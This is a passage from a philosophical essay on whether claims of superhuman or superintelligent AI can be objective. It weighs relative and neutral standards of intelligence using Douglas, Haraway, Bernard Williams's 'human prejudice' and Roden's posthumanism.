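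She also leaves out knowledge that is independent of all human thought. She believes that the world exists independently of people, but thinks nobody yet has a way to tell whether a piece of knowledge does. She suggests that one way might be to meet non-human knowers and compare their knowledge with ours. Language models would be poorly suited to this comparison, because they learned from human writing and would tend to repeat human mistakes. AlphaGo Zero is a better candidate, since it learned Go without studying human games. When it and human masters choose the same opening, that is some evidence that the opening is good and not just a human habit.

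If everyone has the same blind spot, methods can converge and competent observers can agree on something false. Douglas admits that agreement doesn't rule out a group illusion. Critics of the human standard suspect this kind of error, and they need the sense of objectivity that Douglas leaves out in order to describe it. But they still have to explain how anyone could check whether their suspicion is right.

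### A poisonous dose

A bar of dark chocolate contains roughly 500 milligrams of theobromine, which can make a 10-kilogram dog dangerously ill but does an adult human no harm. Dogs are smaller, and they also break theobromine down much more slowly. The toxicity of other poisons varies even more between species. Relative to body weight, a hamster can survive about a thousand times as much dioxin as would kill a guinea pig.

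So nobody can answer the question "Is chocolate poisonous?" without knowing who will eat it and how much. Once we know both, the answer is objective in the first sense, because the dog will fall ill whatever its owner believes. It is also the same from every standpoint, since the owner, a vet and a visitor from another planet could all accept that 500 milligrams is dangerous for this dog, even if the visitor could eat a kilogram. Toxicologists also have a procedure for finding the answer, which has traditionally been to give groups of animals different doses and look for the dose that kills half of them.

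Interests affect whether officials call a chemical toxic. Brown explains in *Is Science Really Value Free and Objective?* that officials must decide how much evidence to require, balancing the risk of declaring a harmful chemical safe against the risk of regulating a harmless one. Suppose 10% of untreated rats develop tumours and a harmful chemical would raise this to 20%. The officials give the chemical to 50 rats and count how many develop tumours.

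| Rule for calling the chemical harmful | Chance of condemning a harmless chemical | Chance of passing a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 rats have tumours | 12% | 19% |
| At least 10 rats have tumours | 2% | 44% |

The manufacturer will prefer the second rule and the people who drink the water will prefer the first. With the same number of rats, no threshold reduces both risks. The choice between the rules therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be, and for whom, but it doesn't affect whether the chemical causes tumours.

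"Relative to humans" works like "poisonous to dogs". A program that beats every living person at chess is superhuman at chess, and this is a fact about the program and the people. It would be subjective if it depended on what somebody felt or believed, as in Douglas's example of how she felt about a film. She would not be wrong about her own feelings if others felt differently, but a dog owner who feels sure that chocolate is harmless to dogs can be wrong.

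People make mistakes when they forget what a claim is relative to. A man who feeds his dog something because the packet says "safe to eat" has forgotten that the label is true for humans and may not be true for dogs. Someone who concludes that a program is most of the way to the highest possible level of intelligence because it has reached the human level makes a similar mistake.

### Carlsen and "any objective metric"

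Goldfeder and colleagues write that Magnus Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess" and is good only by human standards. They add that "by any objective metric" it isn't computationally difficult to play much better than he does.

"Good at chess", like "poisonous", means little without a comparison. Goldfeder and colleagues use the best computers as the comparison instead of people, but that standard is also relative. They also say that with modern computers it isn't particularly difficult to create a program that plays much better than Carlsen, but this still refers to people, because it means that the task isn't difficult for human programmers.

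They might mean perfect play, a standard that doesn't depend on any mind. But even a complete solution of chess would only show which of Carlsen's moves gave away a win or a draw. It would not determine how many such mistakes a good player can make, and with a strict enough limit, the best programs might count as bad at chess too.

Carlsen does well by at least one objective comparison, so the stronger claim that the word "any" suggests, that he does badly by all of them, is false. A strategy is a rule that gives a move for each position. A strategy picked blindly from all possible strategies would play random moves, and Carlsen would beat it practically every time, so he is close to the top of all possible players. This comparison is of no use for organising a tournament, but it makes no reference to human performance and is as independent of anyone's opinion as a comparison with computers.

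If "objective" means settled by a shared procedure, match results are enough. They support both sides, since they place him below the best programs and above other people. If it means free of interests, Goldfeder and colleagues could cite their suspicion that people see their own intelligence as general partly because of an "urge for self-flattery". Comparing people with computers certainly flatters them less, which makes it a useful corrective to vanity but doesn't make it the right comparison.

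They can support the claim that Carlsen is weak compared with the best existing programs. That claim is objective in the first three senses, and they need no stronger one to warn people against treating a human champion as the limit of what is possible.

### A dilemma for the critic

Suppose a critic says both that the human standard is biased and that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. She then faces a dilemma:

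1. Either there is a neutral standard of intelligence that applies to people and machines, or there isn't.
2. If there is, a machine could in principle rank far above people by that standard. Superintelligence is then a coherent idea.
3. If there isn't, the human standard can't be biased by comparison with a neutral one, so it is no more biased than any other.
4. So she has to give up one of her two charges.

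A critic who makes only one of these complaints avoids the dilemma. Goldfeder and colleagues call the human standard biased but propose a superhuman intelligence of their own, so they can accept the second step. Kelly, who calls "smarter than humans" meaningless, can accept that there is no neutral standard, but he would face the dilemma if he also complained that people had measured machines unfairly.

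The second step establishes less than it may seem to. A neutral standard might rank only some minds, or it might show that nothing can be much more intelligent than people. A coherent idea can also describe something nobody can build, such as a perpetual motion machine. A critic who no longer calls superintelligence incoherent can therefore still argue that it is impossible.

In *Acentric Intelligence*, a short paper written for self-education, Aliman tries to combine relative and absolute standards. Aliman compares treating human intelligence as a baseline for the universe to the old belief that the Earth was at its centre. In Aliman's account, levels of intelligence are relative to a civilisation, except for one maximum that everyone would recognise but nobody can reach. Aliman concludes that no civilisation can reliably build something superintelligent relative to itself, but this doesn't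 follow from levels being relative. If people can compare a machine with their own civilisation, as Aliman's proposed test requires, they might find the machine more intelligent. The conclusion depends on the separate claim that algorithms can't reliably produce new explanations of the universe, and that claim would need its own evidence.

### Comparing without a neutral standard

The argument fails at the third step of the dilemma, because standards can be better or worse even if none is neutral. There are at least two ways to show this.

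One test of objectivity is whether a comparison gives the same result by many reasonable standards. Suppose a machine scores 9, 8 and 5 out of 10 for three abilities, and a person scores 6 for each. The machine has the higher total as long as the third ability gets less than two thirds of the weight, so people who disagree about the weights within that range can still agree that the machine is ahead. If the machine had scored 9, 3 and 5, the person would win narrowly with equal weights, and a small change in the weights could reverse the result.

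This is close to what Douglas calls convergent objectivity, and she warns that the methods have to be independent. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings always agree because a formula converts one into the other, so their agreement doesn't show that a thermometer works. An infrared scan would be a better check. Similarly, a model's good results on ten tests may be little better evidence than one if the tests all draw on the same published exams. Less obviously, tests designed by people may share a bias toward rewarding what people find easy to notice.

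Anyone comparing agents must also say which standards are reasonable. Leike and Hutter proved that if every computable environment counts, no agent is ahead of any other by every standard. Someone therefore has to exclude the strange standards, and the best reason for excluding one is usually that it doesn't suit the purpose of the comparison.

The other way to criticise a standard is to show that it fails at its own purpose. A kitchen thermometer accurate to within five degrees is good enough for roasting a chicken but not for detecting a fever, and a nurse can know this without a perfect thermometer. Suppose an air force requires pilots to be at least 1.75 metres tall so that they can reach the controls. If many shorter women can reach them, the rule serves the air force's purpose badly, and a critic can say so without a neutral theory of the ideal pilot.

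Goldfeder and colleagues use this method when they set three conditions for a definition of AGI. The definition must describe something feasible, it must be general if it claims to be, and it must allow people to measure progress. None of these conditions requires a neutral scale of intelligence. But their own definition has trouble meeting the last condition because it leaves open which tasks count as useful, so two testers could disagree about which system learns faster.

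A critic who judges standards by their purpose has to assess each one separately. The human standard suits someone who wants to know whether machines could outmanoeuvre people, since that question compares the two, but not someone who wants to describe every possible kind of intelligence. The critic therefore ends up with many specific complaints but no general verdict that talk of superintelligence is biased. She may also object to the purpose itself, for example if a company designs a test mainly to impress investors. Improving the test wouldn't answer that objection, because it concerns what the company wants.

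### From nowhere and from somewhere

The title of the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1986 book, *The View from Nowhere*, is the best-known expression of the idea that an objective view belongs to nobody in particular. According to Douglas, Nagel holds that objectivity has one basic meaning, which is that an individual's thinking is free from any particular perspective.

Temperature shows why this idea is appealing. "It's chilly" may be true for a visitor from Egypt and false for one from Iceland. "The air is at 15 degrees" is true for both, and a creature that had never felt cold could understand it in terms of the motion of molecules. Each description depends less on who is speaking than the one before. Legg and Hutter tried something similar for intelligence by replacing human test scores with rewards in computable environments.

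Douglas objects that considering many perspectives is not the same as having none, and that in practice nobody can tell whether a claim is free of them all. A defender of Nagel's ideal could answer that we can get closer to it without ever reaching it. This is a fair answer for temperature, because the motion of the molecules remains when we ignore how warm anybody feels, but it is much less convincing for intelligence. If we ignore everybody's view of which tasks matter, the tasks remain, but we no longer have any reason to count one more than another. An overall score requires such a reason, which is why the choice of reference machine caused so much trouble for Legg and Hutter's formula.

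In *Situated Knowledges*, the feminist theorist Donna Haraway (1988) rejects the view from nowhere as a "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything without being anywhere. She argues that all seeing is done by particular bodies and instruments. On walks with her dogs, she wondered how the world looks to an animal with few colour receptors and a large part of its brain devoted to smell. Insects' eyes, microscopes and spy satellites likewise pick up some things and miss others. Someone who knows what an instrument can detect has better reason to trust its results than someone who takes them for the plain truth.

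Haraway rejects relativism as another version of the god trick, because someone who treats all positions as equal is also claiming to stand outside them. This directly answers the third step of the dilemma, that without a neutral standard all the others are equal. For Haraway, people become more objective by saying where they are looking from, accepting responsibility for it and combining their partial views. For a claim that a machine is superhuman, that would mean saying who tested the machine, on what tasks and against which people.

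The main difficulty is how to tell which partial views are better. Haraway thinks there is good reason to trust the views of people with less power, because they are the least likely to overlook that all knowledge involves interpretation. She warns against romanticising these views and says they need critical examination too. But she also looks for knowledge that would help build a world with less domination, and a claim can serve that aim and still be false. A community poisoned by a factory may be the first to notice that something is wrong, and may blame the wrong chemical. Somebody has to test the water to find out which chemical is responsible, and the result should not depend on who deserves to win the argument. Haraway could accept this, since she wants faithful accounts of a real world, but it means a person's social position can't settle whether their claim is true.

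### In defence of a human point of view

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams makes an argument about ethics that resembles the critic's dilemma. He defends the common practice of giving people special consideration because they are human. When people hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, for example, they send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware the person is.

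Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this practice speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. Williams replies roughly as follows:

1. There is no cosmic point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to the universe.
2. People who favour humans need not claim that humans matter to the universe, only that humans matter more to them.
3. A critic who calls this a prejudice must say by what standard it is one.
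4. If the standard comes from human concerns, such as sympathy for those who suffer, it belongs to the same outlook that the critic is condemning.
5. If it is supposed to come from somewhere else, the critic is relying on a cosmic point of view after all.

*The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's announcement of a lecture he gave, quotes him as saying that the critics' view involves an attempt to "project human attitudes onto the universe". He in effect accuses them of anthropomorphism.

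Williams applies the same reasoning to people who call humanity insignificant. Bertrand Russell wrote gloomily about the tininess of the Earth and the vastness of space, while his friend Frank Ramsey said that the size of the universe impressed him less. Anyone who says that humans have very little cosmic importance still assumes that there is a cosmic scale. People can fall into a similar confusion about intelligence. Someone who places humans near the bottom of the scale of all possible minds assumes that such a scale exists, just as someone who places them near the top does.

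Singer thinks what matters about a creature is its own characteristics, such as self-awareness and the ability to suffer. Utilitarians of his kind often imagine an ideal observer who takes in all the world's suffering impartially. Williams thinks that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really let it guide their actions would destroy the planet if they could. That is a good reason not to use the observer as a model for human feeling. It doesn't show that impartial rules are wrong, because a judge can treat strangers fairly without feeling everybody's pain.

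The most damaging reply is that Williams's defence would excuse too much. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends him, lists the philosopher Julian Savulescu's complaints, including that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. A racist could also say that he makes no claim about the universe and simply cares more about his own kind. Williams answers that racists have had to invent reasons, such as the supposed inferiority of their victims, because those victims could demand a justification. Animals can't, he says, so the only question is how people should treat them. But a victim's inability to argue hardly shows that there is nothing to argue about. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of course notes, points out that although people can only take the human point of view, this doesn't settle whether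 humans matter more than other species, since people can decide from that point of view that humans don't.

Williams himself imagines benevolent aliens who have long experience of running peaceful societies and offer to rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some people want to cooperate, and others resist in the name of humanity. Williams thinks that those who cooperate on principle might even have to agree to the removal of the human race, if the aliens had good reasons for it. He ends by asking, "Which side are you on?" The question is effective against anyone who claims to have no loyalties, but being loyal to one side doesn't make its arguments right.

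A machine that could argue about how people treat it would be in the aliens' position, and people could no longer regard its treatment as theirs alone to decide. It might also have its own opinion about which abilities matter. People would then need some way to discuss the two standards, even if neither was objective.

Williams's argument is about importance, so it doesn't apply to every judgment of ability. People can tell who won a game of chess without a cosmic point of view. But the argument does apply to choosing tasks for an overall measure, since people choose them according to what they think is important. If Williams is right, Bostrom doesn't need to apologise for the phrase "domains of interest" when the interest is human, because there is no cosmic interest to use instead. But then a machine that exceeded people in all those domains would be superior in the ways people care about,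 and nobody could claim that it was also superior from the point of view of the universe.

### Minds that people might not understand

Williams's aliens share enough with people to argue with them. The philosopher David Roden thinks that future minds might not. In the distant future, he argues, technology might produce agents descended from people or their machines that are too strange for people to interpret. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, contrasts this with what he calls bounded posthumanism, which holds that any such agent must resemble human agents in certain basic ways:

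1. There are conditions that every agent must meet.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can work out that these conditions apply to all agents.
3. Human beings know that they are agents.
4. So human beings can work out conditions that apply to all agents.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. So human beings can work out some of what posthumans would have to be like.

The conditions usually concern language and reasons. For the philosopher Robert Brandom, whose work Roden examines, real thought requires the ability to give reasons and ask for them according to shared rules. One could train a parrot to say "red" whenever it saw something red, but it wouldn't know that whatever is red must be coloured. Donald Davidson made a related argument about the claim that a dog knows its master is home. If the master is also president of the bank, does the dog know that the president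 of the bank is home? Davidson thought such questions had no clear answer without language. If Brandom is right, any posthuman that really thought would have to take part in a practice of giving reasons, however odd its body was.

Roden counts Reza Negarestani among the writers who expect drastic technological change but keep an anthropocentric ideal of rational "self-mastery". Negarestani has dismissed posthumanism as a cult. They disagree about whether reason, as people know it, limits what any mind could be like. If it does, no one can meaningfully describe the possibility of a mind wholly beyond human understanding. Roden thinks the limits are unknown, and that to find out what posthumans are like, people might have to make them or become them.

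The bounded view is weakest at its second step. People can know that they are agents without knowing which of their features every agent must share. Someone who had seen only birds fly might conclude that everything that flies has feathers. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden adds that accounts like Brandom's ultimately depend on how an idealised interpreter who knew all the relevant facts would interpret a creature's behaviour. If so, these accounts may describe only the agents that such an interpreter could recognise. A defender of the bounded view can ask what it would mean to call something an agent if nobody, however well informed, could interpret its behaviour as acting for a reason.

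This question is a serious problem for Roden, who raises a version of it himself. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) asks what an agent is and admits that his position rules out a purely conceptual answer. Without any conditions for agency, it is hard to say why a posthuman would be an agent and a hurricane would not. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, Roden (2010) compares posthumans that people could not understand to Immanuel Kant's "thing-in-itself", a thing as it is apart from how it appears. Kant held that people can know nothing about such things. If posthumans were like that, nobody could say anything about them, including that they were intelligent.

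Roden gives a partial answer by describing posthumans by their relation to people. In his view, a robot still belongs to the human world as long as it needs to serve human purposes in order to exist. It would become posthuman by becoming independent. An observer could in principle check this without understanding anything the robot thought, for example by finding out whether it still relied on people for electricity and repairs. People often make limited predictions of this kind about things they can't follow. For example, a beginner can be sure that she will lose to a chess program even if she can't see the point of any of its moves.

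The beginner can be sure only because she knows what it means to win at chess. Likewise, if people competed with an incomprehensible machine for a power station, they could see who got it, and if the machine did, they could call it better at getting power stations. But they couldn't judge how well it did at something they had no concept of. They could call it strange, and perhaps dangerous, but not more intelligent than they were.
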